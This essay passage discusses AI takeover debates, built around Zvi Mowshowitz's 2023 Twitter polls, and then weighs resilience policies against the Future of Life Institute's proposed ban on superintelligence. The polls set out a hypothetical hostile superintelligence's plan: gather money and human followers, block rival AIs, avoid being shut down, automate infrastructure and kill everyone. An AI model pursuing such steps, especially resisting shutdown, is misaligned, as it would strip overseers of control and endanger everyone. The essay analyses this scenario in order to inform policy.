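In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz ran a series of Twitter polls to find out which step in an AI takeover people find hard to believe. The polls were about a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet. It was smarter and much faster than people and could copy itself, but it could not improve its own design or invent fundamentally new technology. This is close to the deflationary view, because the AI had to succeed with human-level methods.

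The superintelligence's plan was deliberately dull. It would make money, pay or persuade people to do things, prevent other superintelligences from existing and keep gathering power. If people noticed, it would have to avoid being shut down. Then its human followers would take control, and it would automate the infrastructure and kill everyone. Mowshowitz asked whether each step would work if the earlier ones had.

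Most respondents thought the AI could make money and hire people. They were most divided on whether it could stop other superintelligences, with 48.6% expecting this step to fail and 43.7% expecting it to work. 34.1% thought the whole plan would probably succeed, and 49.1% thought it would not. The rest apparently only wanted to see the results.

These figures do not represent the public or experts, because the respondents were people who saw the polls on Mowshowitz's account and chose to answer. Many of them probably followed him because they were already interested in AI risk. They also seem to have had trouble with the polls' conditions. About a third said that humanity would survive even after a hostile superintelligence had taken over the world and automated everything it needed. Mowshowitz thinks that mostly the same people rejected each of the later steps, and that some of them had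 never accepted the scenario.

He agrees with the respondents about which step matters most. If other superintelligences exist, they can fight back, and the contest becomes fairer. Karnofsky and his critics disagree about the same question, which is more about how many powerful AIs there are and where their loyalties lie than about how intelligent any one of them is.

Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the plan is easy by comparison. He does not expect people to agree to switch such an AI off while it is making many of them rich, and by then switching it off might require shutting down most of the internet. Some respondents objected that if human-level methods were enough to take over the world, people would already have done it. He answers that people are bad at coordinating large schemes, have little time and attention, and fear what will happen to them if they fail. This is a reasonable answer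 for a leader with a few hundred followers, but it is less convincing for large states, which have millions of staff and have tried to conquer the world, or large parts of it, without success.

### Resilience or a ban?

People who hold the two views tend to recommend different policies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They expect some accidents and attacks, and want societies to limit the damage, recover and learn. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an AI was responsible. They would also use the kinds of checks on AI that companies already use on staff and machines, such as audits and limits on what each system may do without approval.

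Some proponents of the deflationary view oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce as computing gets cheaper, and would give the chosen companies a great deal of power. Everyone would also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could cause trouble everywhere at once. Anyone who worries about AI-enabled coups has reason to share these concerns.

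The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its more than 100,000 signatories include the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban makes sense if the strong view is true, because we could not then rely on resilience, which requires survivors who are still free to learn from what went wrong.

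Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be only a villain with servants could still support a ban, because a villain with 300 million copies and no fear of death would be bad enough. But the ban might not cover that danger. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a company could run millions of copies of a system no better than a competent professional without building anything that fits that description. For the dangers that remain if the deflationary view is right, it would be more useful to limit how many copies one organisation can run in secret and what it lets them control.

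A ban would also need countries to trust one another. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and put the technology under an international agency. The plan would have removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Stalin refused, since America and its allies could have outvoted him. Dung thinks AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so profitable and its dangers are less obvious. Control is easier for now because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres full of chips from very few factories. This will help less if later models need fewer chips.

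Each policy also has a downside if its supporters are wrong about superintelligence. An unnecessary ban could delay medicines and other discoveries. The statement's support for useful AI tools is meant to avoid this, but it would be hard to tell when a medical research system had become a superintelligence. If the strong view is true and governments rely on resilience alone, they may never be able to correct the mistake.

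Some measures make sense on either view, such as improving the monitoring of new diseases, as RAND recommends, and repairing flaws in the software that runs power grids. Both sides also have reason to want companies to report dangerous incidents and protect employees who speak out. Without such reports, governments could miss the failed attempts that the sceptics expect to learn from. A country that lets AI run its electricity supply could also keep engineers who have practised running it by hand.

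The two sides even agree in part about research. Narayanan wants regulators to concentrate on AI that improves itself with no people left in the process, and Bostrom's machine pulls ahead of everyone in this same phase. Inspectors who watched for it would be useful to both sides. But supporters of the ban would want companies to stop before that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor would let them continue as long as people remained in control.
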